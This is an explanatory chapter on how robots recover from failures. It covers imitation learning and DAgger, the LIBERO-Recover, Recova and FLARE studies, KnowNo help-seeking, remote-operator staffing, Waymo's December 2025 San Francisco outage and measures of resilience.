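Replanning has the same limitation because it searches for a sequence of available actions that leads from the present state to the goal. If the last tomato has burst on the floor, no such sequence leads to a salad with tomato. A classical planner that searches every possibility can establish this if its description of the kitchen is correct. A language model may instead produce a plausible plan that begins by taking another tomato from the empty refrigerator. When the robot finds no tomato there, it may request another plan.

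The robot may not detect that it has reached a dead end, such as when it has cut the lettuce on a contaminated board. If it does detect the mistake, it can follow a new plan to wash the board and fetch fresh lettuce, but only if there is some left. If none is left, it can offer to serve the fried chicken without the salad.

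## Teaching the control policy to recover

If a robot drops a tomato, a sensible plan is to pick it up, wash it and carry on, but the robot can do this only if its control policy can pick up a tomato from the floor. If the policy was trained only on demonstrations in which nothing went wrong, its training data contain no examples of a tomato on the floor or of the movements needed to retrieve one.

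Most control policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task while software records the camera images and movements, and the policy learns to reproduce the movement a person made in each situation. Skilled demonstrators rarely drop anything, so the recordings cover only the narrow range of situations that arise when the task goes well.

### How one mistake leads to more

If the gripper drifts a centimetre off the demonstrated path to the lettuce, the next camera image differs slightly from any in the training data. The next movement is therefore less reliable and the gripper drifts further, a problem researchers call compounding error.

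Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how a policy's mistakes can accumulate. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a situation from the demonstrations, and let T be the number of actions in the task. If mistakes did not affect later actions, the policy would make about Tε mistakes. Because mistakes do affect later actions, the number can grow in proportion to T²ε.

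For example, a policy that makes a mistake in 0.1% of familiar situations might perform a task of 400 movements, which takes 20 seconds at 20 movements a second. If its mistakes were independent, it would make 0.4 per run on average. If every movement after the first mistake were also wrong, it would average about 70. Real policies usually fall between these extremes, since many small deviations correct themselves.

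Demonstrations can also teach a policy to rely on the wrong evidence. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, point out that arm position and task progress are closely linked in successful recordings. In these recordings, whenever the arm is above the salad bowl, the gripper is holding a tomato. The policy may therefore learn to open the gripper whenever the arm is above the bowl, even if the gripper is empty. This would explain why so many policies move an empty gripper to the destination instead of going back for the object.

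### DAgger: corrections where the policy needs them

More demonstrations of the same kind add little, because they cover the same situations. Ross and his co-authors proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects data in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and software records the situations it reaches.
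3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those situations.
4. The policy trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

If the policy tends to drift to the left of the lettuce, the second round of data will show how to get back from there. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, a kart race and *Super Mario Bros.*, where it did better than earlier methods.

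"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" also proves that DAgger can reduce the extra cost of the policy's mistakes from about T²ε to about uTε. Here T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the error rate in the situations the policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. Corrections therefore help most when the expert can still put a mistake right. If a tomato drops onto the counter, the expert can pick it up in a few movements, so u is small. If one wrong movement can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for ordinary imitation.

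Labeling every recorded image with the correct action is impractical for a robot with many joints. In a common variant, a person watches the robot, takes control when it goes wrong, and then hands control back. The recorded takeover becomes new training data.

### LIBERO-Recover: starting from a real failure

The best policies succeed on nearly every standard LIBERO task, where each run starts from a tidy scene. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests what happens when a run starts from a failure instead. To create the starting scenes, the team ran six policies on LIBERO's 130 tasks without adding disturbances and recorded their failures. A vision-language model classified each failure and located its start in the video, and software retrieved the state of the simulator around that time. People checked the model's classifications. The finished set has 2,178 starting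 scenes in four levels of difficulty.

The last column below shows how often one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, finished the original task. Each range covers four groups of tasks.

| Level | What recovery requires | Kitchen example | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Action retry | Repeating the action | The gripper closed beside a tomato that has not moved | 39–57% |
| 2. Action adaptation | Changing the action | The dressing bottle has fallen over, so the gripper must approach from another side | 12–42% |
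| 3. Object state recovery | Restoring the object first | The salad bowl is upside down | 9–25% |
| 4. Environmental recovery | Restoring something else first | A pan has slid in front of the bowl | 0–9% |

None of the six policies tested succeeded even once at level 4 on LIBERO-100, the group with the most tasks. The best result at that level in any group was 12.4%. The decline from level to level isn't perfectly regular, and the hardest levels have the fewest scenes, but the overall pattern is clear. Policies can often repeat or adjust a movement, but they rarely take a different action first to make that movement possible.

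The next table compares success from tidy scenes with success from failures, for OpenVLA-OFT and another VLA, GR00T N1.5:

| Group of tasks | OpenVLA-OFT: tidy start / after failure | GR00T N1.5: tidy start / after failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.6% / 15.6% | 92.0% / 5.7% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.4% / 32.6% | 92.0% / 26.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% / 24.6% | 86.0% / 26.3% |
| LIBERO-100 | 94.5% / 19.3% | 76.0% / 13.3% |

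The 16% to 33% figures measure how OpenVLA-OFT performs after serious failures, not how often it recovers from its own mistakes. The scenes come from failures of several policies, and the researchers kept only those in which simply continuing was not enough, so the set excludes slips that a policy corrected at once. Half of the trials also start with the gripper fully closed, which almost never happens in standard LIBERO runs. The benchmark does not show how common these serious failures are.

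Some of the published scores also look doubtful. OpenVLA-OFT and another policy, π0, have identical scores to one decimal place in seven of 16 results, including all four levels of LIBERO-100. This is unlikely to be chance and may be a copying error. The other policies still show the same general weakness.

### Two further measures

Besides the recovery success rate, the benchmark has two other measures. Recovery degradation compares performance before the failure, M_pre, with performance after it, M_post. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

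RD = 1 − M_post / M_pre

The policies' average success rate on LIBERO-100 fell from 26.2% before the failure to 0.3% after it, a relative drop of 99%. On LIBERO-Spatial, it fell from 15.0% to 6.7%, a relative drop of 55%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the decline to repeated failed attempts, which push objects into increasingly unfamiliar positions. For example, a policy that keeps bumping the lettuce may knock it off the counter.

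Recovery consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of a policy's success rates on different tasks, so a policy that fails at every task gets a perfect score. The two policies built on video-prediction models had the highest consistency, at 0.87 and 0.88, and the researchers describe their recovery as more stable. But at the easiest level they succeeded only 18% and 15% of the time on average, compared with 30% to 48% for the four VLAs. Their high consistency may reflect uniformly poor results.

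### Shorter chunks and recovery demonstrations

A policy can be made to recover better without new training data by having it make fewer movements between images. When the researchers increased this number from 4 to 32, recovery became less successful in all four groups of tasks. At 20 movements a second, the robot was acting without a new image for 1.6 seconds instead of 0.2. The drawback of making fewer movements between images is that the robot has to run its policy more often.

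The obvious remedy is to demonstrate recovery. Four people steered the simulated robot out of 413 failures and recorded 3,184 successful recoveries. The researchers mixed these recordings with the original demonstrations and trained both VLAs on the mixture. Recoveries made up 40% of the recorded frames. The final test excluded the 413 failures.

| | Before | With recovery demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
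| GR00T N1.5, after a failure | 17.8% | 21.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, after a failure | 23.0% | 25.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, tidy start | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, tidy start | 97.1% | 96.6% |

These are averages over the four groups. Both VLAs recovered slightly more often, but their success from a tidy start barely changed. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve because it already succeeded 97% of the time. GR00T N1.5 is a better test because it failed in about 13% of ordinary runs, and 3,184 recovery demonstrations reduced that rate by less than one percentage point.

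Liu, Zhang and their co-authors suggest that recovery depends on detecting a failure as well as knowing the right movements. The policy receives the same instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", before and after a failure. It isn't told that a bowl is now in the way and should be moved first. In one example, a policy trained on the recoveries still reached straight for the bottle and pushed the bowl further into its path.

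### Recova: a second policy for recovery

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two policies. One performs the task and receives the task instruction, such as "stack the rings in size order". The other restores the scene and receives an instruction that describes the repair, such as "push the stuck ring down". A vision-language model selects which one runs.

Training begins in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real workstation. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, builds the twin from camera recordings and the robot's past movements. The agent adjusts the positions and contact properties of the simulated objects until a replayed movement looks the same in the simulation as in the real video. It then attempts the task in the twin. When an attempt fails, the agent diagnoses the failure, names the repair, and writes and tests a program to perform it.

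The task policy first trains on successful attempts at the task, and the recovery policy first trains on successful repairs. The agent developed 25 recovery skills for four real tasks. Some put things back as they were, such as by standing a fallen object upright. Others move an object within reach for the next step, or grip an object differently after a failed attempt.

On the real robot, the software then works in a loop:

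1. **Monitor:** While the task policy works, Gemini 3.8 Flash checks images from four cameras every 20 seconds to see whether the task is complete.
2. **Detect:** Every ten seconds, it compares recent images with the initial scene, decides whether to intervene, and names a repair if one is necessary.
3. **Decide:** If the scene is undisturbed but the robot is stuck, a person finishes the task. If something is out of place and the recovery policy has learned the repair, it gets up to 50 seconds to carry it out. If it hasn't learned the repair, or fails, a person does it.
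4. **Verify:** The model checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. If it is, the arm returns to its starting position and the task policy begins again.

After two interventions in a row, a person demonstrates the whole task to prevent an endless cycle of failure and repair. The loop is slower than monitors that read a policy's activations. A failure check typically takes 4.5 seconds, so the robot may continue for nearly 15 seconds after a mistake. That delay is acceptable when a ring is stuck on a peg, but far too long when chicken is burning in a pan.

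Each recording then goes to the policy that can learn from it:

| What happened | Which policy trains on it |
| --- | --- |
| The task policy completed the task | Task policy |
| A person completed the task | Task policy |
| A person repaired the scene | Recovery policy |
| The recovery policy repaired the scene, and the check confirmed it | Recovery policy |
| A policy failed | Neither |

This is a form of DAgger, because the person's demonstrations begin in situations the robot reached by itself. It takes less work than the original method because the person acts only when the robot can't continue. One operator supervised four workstations at once.

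### How well Recova worked

The researchers tested the system on four tasks with two-armed robots, making 20 attempts at each task with each version:

| Version | Pack a pencil box | Stack rings | Draw a mahjong tile | Discard a tile | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First task policy | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After DAgger training | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| With recovery skills as well | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

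Most of the improvement came from training the task policy further, which made failures less common. The experiment did not test training on the same number of ordinary demonstrations, so it does not show how much of the 53.7-point gain came from collecting data where the robot failed.

Recovery skills raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 80, another ten percentage points. The difference could still be chance, although all four tasks improved. The gains were largest in packing the pencil box and stacking rings, where one misplaced object blocks every later step.

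Human intervention also fell. During data collection for the task of drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round (87.5%) and in none of the seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are too few to show that the robot no longer needed help. Even if the true intervention rate were 35%, seven episodes in a row would pass without intervention about one time in twenty. In a later 14-minute session on four workstations, people were in control for 11% of the total time.

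Recova also did well in simulation, where it used recovery programs instead of a learned recovery policy. On LIBERO-Pro, which moves objects or changes the instruction, it succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the best competing system and 33.5% for a published version of its underlying task policy used alone. But when the task policy ran out of time, the recovery program could take over and finish the task, so Recova's score combines the benefits of repairing the scene, working longer and having a second way to do the task.

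### Why Recova gained more from recovery data

Recovery demonstrations hardly changed success from a tidy start in LIBERO-Recover, while recovery skills raised it by ten points in Recova. The studies' different designs are a plausible explanation for this apparent disagreement.

In LIBERO-Recover, a single policy had to detect the failure, choose a repair and carry it out, given only the original instruction. In Recova, a large vision-language model detects the failure and chooses the repair, and the recovery policy only has to carry out a short instruction such as "push the stuck ring down". The recovery policy's training data also never pair the same instruction with both an ordinary movement and a repair movement.

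Recova's data also match the robot's work more closely than LIBERO-Recover's do. They come from the same workstation and four tasks, and each new round of training covers the failures that remain. LIBERO-Recover collected its demonstrations in a single round, across 110 kinds of task.

Recova's figures aren't directly comparable with LIBERO-Recover's because they measure different things. Recova's rise from 23.8% to 87.5% is for complete tasks that begin normally, and most of it didn't come from recovery skills. LIBERO-Recover's 25.4% is for tasks that begin after a failure. The closest match in Recova is the drop from 18 failures to 10 when the researchers switched on the recovery skills, equivalent to recovering from about 44% of them. Even this comparison is rough, since Recova's robots had up to three minutes per attempt and LIBERO-Recover's simulated arm had 26 seconds. A fair test would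 run the same policy on the same failures with and without a separate recovery policy, which neither study did.

### FLARE: training to retry and training to reset

FLARE comes closer to separating the two kinds of training. Its "retry" training covers cases where the arm is in an unusual position but the objects are fine, while its "reset" training covers cases where an object is in a state the task policy can't handle, such as a toppled cup.

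Retry training needs no recordings of failures. The software divides a successful demonstration into segments, such as grasping the tomato and placing it. Between segments, it inserts a random arm movement, then a movement back to where the next segment begins. The policy trains on the return movement and what follows, but not on the random movement. It therefore learns to take the right next step from many positions, rather than inferring the task's progress from the arm's position.

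Reset training does need failures:

1. The policy attempts the task hundreds of times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro examines the videos. It identifies the failures that require a reset and the object that needs it.
2. Software recreates the failed arrangement, for example a coffee pod stuck in its holder, and places it in new scenes.
3. People demonstrate about 20 repairs for each object. The software expands these to 500 with the same random movements.
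4. The policy learns each repair in a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system can switch on when a monitor calls for that repair.

In nine simulated task settings with 50 attempts each, FLARE raised the average success of the VLA π0.5 from 72.2% to 84.0%. Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts separately in four of these settings, two for making coffee and two for assembling three blocks. These are the averages:

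| Version | Success |
| --- | --- |
| π0.5 without FLARE | 60.5% |
| Reset training only | 65.5% |
| Retry training only | 70.0% |
| Both | 73.5% |
| Both, with a person choosing the repairs | 80.5% |

Retry training helped more than reset training and needs less human effort. This fits LIBERO-Recover's finding that policies adjust a movement more easily than they restore a scene. Adding resets to retries gained 3.5 points, or seven attempts out of 200, which could be due to chance. The gain was larger when a person chose the repairs, which suggests that the monitor often picked the wrong moment or the wrong repair.

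The repairs themselves were also difficult. The robot reset the lid of the coffee machine in 84% of attempts but a coffee pod in only 24%, because it had to grasp a toppled pod, turn it and stand it up with a simple gripper. On a real arm, FLARE raised success at stacking three blocks from 62.5% to 75% and at inserting a U-shaped block from 45% to 55%. Each task was attempted 40 times, so these gains are five and four more successes, respectively.

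### Learning from good and bad attempts

Recova's policies never train on failed attempts, although these also contain information. The company Physical Intelligence uses that information to train a VLA called π∗0.6 by reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour using a score for its results (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). The company's announcement of the model (2025) compares this training to learning a trade, first through instruction, then coaching, then practice.

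The training method, RECAP, works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A second model, the value function, learns from all the recordings to predict how much longer the task will take from any given moment.
3. Software uses these predictions to judge whether each action went better or worse than expected.
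4. The VLA trains on all the actions, with a label that marks each one as good or bad. When the robot works, the software supplies the label for "good".

For example, suppose the value function predicts that the salad needs 40 more movements. Ten movements later, the tomato is on the floor and the prediction is 50. The predicted total has risen from 40 to 60, so the software labels those ten movements as bad. If the robot then picks up the tomato and the prediction falls quickly, the software labels the recovery as good. These labels let the VLA learn from the whole attempt without learning to repeat the mistake.

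The difference between expected and actual progress is called the advantage. With V for the value, r for the reward at each movement and N for the number of movements between predictions, the advantage of an action at time t is:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + Vₜ₊ₙ − Vₜ, with n = N

In the example, each movement has a reward of −1, and the value is minus the number of movements left. The advantage is then −10 − 50 + 40 = −20.

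Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the work completed in a given time on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It also assembled packaging boxes that a factory used.

These results come from the company, and the long runs are demonstrations rather than controlled comparisons. The results also don't show how much of the improvement comes from better recovery, because a robot can complete more work by moving faster or making fewer mistakes, even if it handles each mistake no better than before. To measure recovery, the researchers would have to start π∗0.6 from failures, as LIBERO-Recover does with other policies.

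Physical Intelligence released a successor, π0.7, in 2026. According to the website Live in the Future, the company trained it on data from many robots, videos of people and recordings of robots working autonomously. Its instructions can include the desired speed and quality of the work, which helps it learn from recordings of uneven quality without learning to copy the poor behaviour. The site reports that this general model matched the company's specialised models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. If that is correct, a robot may not need separate practice for every task, though this is not evidence that π0.7 recovers better than the specialised models.

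## Stopping safely and handing over to people

Training makes failures rarer, but the salad robot will eventually run out of retries, repairs and new plans. It then has to reach a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without harming people, itself or its surroundings. It also has to get help from a person.

### What counts as a safe state

A robot arm on a workbench can lock its joints and hold its position for days. A two-legged robot can't, because it stays upright only by constantly adjusting its motors. If someone cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto that person. A driverless car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks other traffic, including ambulances.

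Machine-safety standards classify stops by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once. In category 1, the machine brakes under control and then loses power. In category 2, it brakes and the motors stay powered. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a safety device such as a light curtain can trigger. Cutting the power works well for an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking robot would have to sit or lie down first. In 2025, ISO was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance.

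Stopping the robot doesn't always make its surroundings safe. If the salad robot locks its joints at step 11, the pan stays on the heat and the chicken may catch fire, so the robot should switch off the stove first. If it has to stop at step 8, it should first put down the knife. Some states are also safe only for a limited time. Raw chicken can lie on the board for a few minutes while the robot waits for help, but not for several hours.

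The driverless car industry uses the term "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over to the side of the road. Several companies design their cars to do this if the cars cannot reach a remote operator in time, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report objects that a car may need the operator's guidance to pull over.

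### KnowNo: asking when the choice is unclear

A robot can avoid some failures by asking before it acts. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo that lets the user choose how often the robot should get things right, and asks as many questions as that requires:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
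2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads off the probability of each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias that arises when the options are sentences of different lengths.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

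The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which also sets the alarm thresholds of many runtime monitors. Here the calibration data are past situations in which a person has marked the right option. Suppose there are nine of them, and the model gave the right option these probabilities:

0.92, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.35, 0.12

If the owner wants the right option to be in the set 80% of the time, the threshold is the eighth-highest value, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That value is 0.35. For a target of 70%, it is the seventh-highest, 0.47. Now the owner says "put the tomatoes in the bowl", and there are two bowls on the counter:

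| Option | Probability | Kept at 80% | Kept at 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Put them in the glass bowl | 0.48 | yes | yes |
| B. Put them in the steel bowl | 0.38 | yes | no |
| C. Put them on the plate | 0.08 | no | no |
| D. Put them in the refrigerator | 0.04 | no | no |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.02 | no | no |

With the 80% target, the robot asks which bowl to use. With the 70% target, it uses the glass bowl without asking.

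In a task with several steps, each choice affects the situations that follow, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one data point and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If the threshold is no higher than that score, the set includes the right option at every step. A twenty-step salad gives the model more chances to be unsure than a three-step task, so its threshold would probably be lower and the robot would ask more questions.

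The researchers tested this on a real arm that sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The target was 75%. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds the likeliest options until their total probability reaches a chosen level:

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
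| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |

KnowNo came within a percentage point of its target and asked fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still needed a person in nearly every trial. It used PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, and a better model should need less help. The guarantee does not depend on the model's quality. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to pick options D and E, KnowNo still met its target by asking for help more often.

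The guarantee for completed tasks also requires that the description of the scene is right, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the person gives the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers. The report by Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a driverless taxi that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

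A robot also needs a plan for when nobody answers. Shirasaka and colleagues built a household robot that asks a person where an object is and, if that doesn't work, asks a language model. The model's guess is good enough for finding tomatoes, but not for deciding whether a guest can eat walnuts.

### A button for failures the robot doesn't notice

KnowNo helps only when the model's probabilities show that it is unsure. A robot that has misheard "lettuce" as "lemons" may be confident and not ask for help. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that people nearby can interrupt by pressing a single button on a tablet. The button signals only that something has gone wrong. A language model then infers the mistake from the original order and the list of skills the robot has carried out, and chooses new steps.

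The researchers tested the button in a mock restaurant, where the robot took orders and served them. The robot delivered the right items in 21 of 38 trials (55%) without the button and in 43 of 50 (86%) with it. However, the two groups had different participants, and only eight of the 43 successes needed the button. Without those eight, the second group's success rate would have been 70%, so the button accounts for about half of the improvement, and the rest could be chance.

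Participants pressed the button only eight times, so every press seems to have led to a success. Apparently nobody reported the seven remaining failures. Terashima and colleagues found that some people did not notice the robot's mistakes even though they were watching it closely at an event. Someone who has left the kitchen while the robot cooks would notice even fewer mistakes.

The button also made people less anxious, although most never used it. Their average anxiety rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a five-point scale.

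### How many robots can one person help?

Calling a person works only if somebody is free to answer. If each robot makes λ requests an hour and each request takes h minutes, one operator can serve at most this many robots:

N = 60 / (λh)

Suppose each car in a fleet of driverless taxis asks for help once an hour, and the operator needs half a minute to answer. One operator could then serve 120 cars, but only by working without a pause. Requests arrive at irregular times, so a queue forms long before that point. If ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, a standard formula for random arrivals and variable handling times gives an average wait of hρ / (1 − ρ):

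| Cars per operator | Operator busy | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 33% | 15 seconds |
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |

Operators who share one queue do better than this, because a request can go to whoever is free.

All seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. But Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published its staffing. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one agent for about every 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road, each could take up at most 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour on average.

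These calculations assume that the cars ask for help independently. With 800 cars and 20 operators, the example fleet would receive about 13 requests a minute and could answer 40. The operators would be idle two-thirds of the time, and chance alone would practically never cause a serious backlog. But a power cut that switches off the traffic lights affects all the cars at once. Suppose each car now asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. Each operator can still answer only two requests a minute, so each of the 40 cars sharing an operator gets an answer every 20 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving and ten waiting, so half the fleet is standing still at any moment.

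### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Something similar happened to Waymo when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. The company had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

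The California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate driverless taxis, asked what had gone wrong. Waymo (2026) replied in January. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, answered in February on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
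| --- | --- |
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the electrical substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
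| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the total overstates the problem at dark signals. It has not disclosed how long the stops lasted or where they happened, which the city argues it needs to know to plan for emergencies.

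The city's own count is much lower, at 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It covers only complaints that named a place, and staff had more urgent work than filing reports. In seven of the 42 incidents, cars blocked public transport. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car, while the city documented at least four. Waymo told KQED for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved another 62 cars.

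The surge also overwhelmed the people answering Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. A fleet therefore needs enough people to answer calls from the public as well as requests from the cars. KQED reports that a state law due to take effect by July 2026 requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

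Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the disruption an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and argued that the company should have suspended the service as soon as problems began. The timing of the city's reports supports suspending early, since the disruption continued for at least two hours after the service stopped. Cars without passengers still have to get off the road and may meet more dark junctions on the way.

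Waiting for confirmation was a reasonable precaution for a single car. Waymo introduced these checks early on, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages. Stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

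Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and its staff can also mark a whole region as having no power. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News, 2026) quotes a product director as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. This addresses the cause of the December backlog, but it would not help with a different shared disturbance, such as an earthquake that blocks streets and cuts phone connections. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. KQED reported that by the summer of 2026, city officials were asking Waymo about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July.

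### Will people always be needed?

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that people should remain a permanent part of the design in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. AI systems can handle the kinds of variation that their data represent, the argument goes, but a crisis often combines failures in ways that nobody has recorded. More advanced AI would not remove this problem, because surprise is built into such closely connected systems. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore propose "bounded autonomy", in which the machine's freedom to act depends on the task and on how much harm a mistake could do. They describe four arrangements:

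| Arrangement | The person's role | Suggested use | Kitchen equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out of the loop | None during normal operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds | The arm stops when it touches a hand |
| On the loop | Supervises and can take over | Predictive maintenance | The owner watches the robot wash lettuce |
| In the loop | Must approve an action first | Restoring service after a failure | The robot asks before serving walnuts |
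| In command | Sets goals, limits and rules | Crises and disaster recovery | The owner bans frying when nobody is home |

Waymo's confirmation checks put a person in the loop at individual junctions, whereas marking a region as having no power puts a person in command, because that one decision covers hundreds of cars. The change fits well with Sharma and Pursiainen's recommendation of human command in crises. It also shows that a system can keep people involved without asking them more questions.

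The paper is a conceptual argument and does not test whether people handle surprises better than machines. It acknowledges that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis, and recommends training with simulations and exercises.

Others treat human help mainly as training data that should reduce the robot's later need for help. In Recova's small trial on one task, takeovers fell from seven in eight episodes to none in seven. Waymo's changes are also partly of this kind, because the company describes its confirmation checks as a precaution from early deployment that it is now refining.

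This approach works best for failures that happen often, such as a ring stuck on a peg. Citywide power cuts are too rare to provide much data, and the next disaster may look different. The two positions are compatible if people gradually stop helping with routine problems but remain responsible for rare ones.

Staffing then becomes harder. Suppose training cuts the example fleet's normal request rate to one per car every ten hours, and the company then assigns each operator 400 cars instead of 40. The operator is normally still busy only a third of the time. But if a new kind of disturbance makes every car request help after ten minutes of driving, each car will wait more than three hours for an answer, compared with ten minutes if the operator had only 40 cars.

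## What deployments show, and how resilience is measured

A success rate doesn't show how often a fleet of robots will request help or how long each request will take to handle, and anyone staffing the fleet needs to know both.

### Six measures

- **Task success:** the share of tasks in which the robot reaches the goal.
- **Interventions per hour:** how often a person has to step in.
- **Mean time between failures:** the hours of operation divided by the number of failures.
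- **Time to recover:** the average time from a failure until normal work resumes, including any wait for help.
- **Share recovered unaided:** the failures that the robot puts right by itself, divided by all failures.
- **Harm done:** injuries, damage and waste.

Suppose two robots each work for 100 hours, and each completes 90 of 100 salads. In both kitchens, a person clears up after every ruined salad:

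| | Robot A | Robot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 90% | 90% |
| Failures | 60 | 30 |
| Repaired by the robot / by a person / by nobody | 50 / 0 / 10 | 3 / 17 / 10 |
| Interventions per hour | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Mean time between failures | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Time to recover | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Share recovered unaided | 83% | 10% |
| Harm done | 10 wasted salads | 10 wasted salads, 4 broken bowls, 1 cut finger |

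A buyer who looked only at the time between failures would choose robot B, which fails half as often, even though its owner has to step in 27 times instead of ten. If only salads made without help counted as successes, robot A would still score 90%, while robot B would drop to 73%, assuming each of the 17 repairs was to a different salad.

Average recovery time and the share of failures recovered unaided are both easy to distort. A failure that nobody repairs has no recovery time, so a robot that gives up on the hard cases gets a better average. The share recovered unaided depends on a full count of failures, but a robot's own log contains only those it detected, so the log can show a normal run even if the robot cut the lettuce on a dirty board.

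### Figure 02 at BMW

The American company Figure tested its humanoid robot Figure 02 for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture to within 5 millimetres, and conventional industrial robots then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts loaded. Two robots shared this work, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

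Figure set three targets. A cycle should take 84 seconds, the robot should place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and nobody should have to pause or reset it during a shift. Figure says it logged every intervention but gives neither the total nor the accuracy the robots achieved.

A ten-hour shift has about 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot could get about four of them wrong and still roughly meet the accuracy target. To also meet the intervention target, the robot would have to correct those four errors itself, or a worker would have to straighten the part by hand without pausing the robot, which Figure's definition would not count as an intervention.

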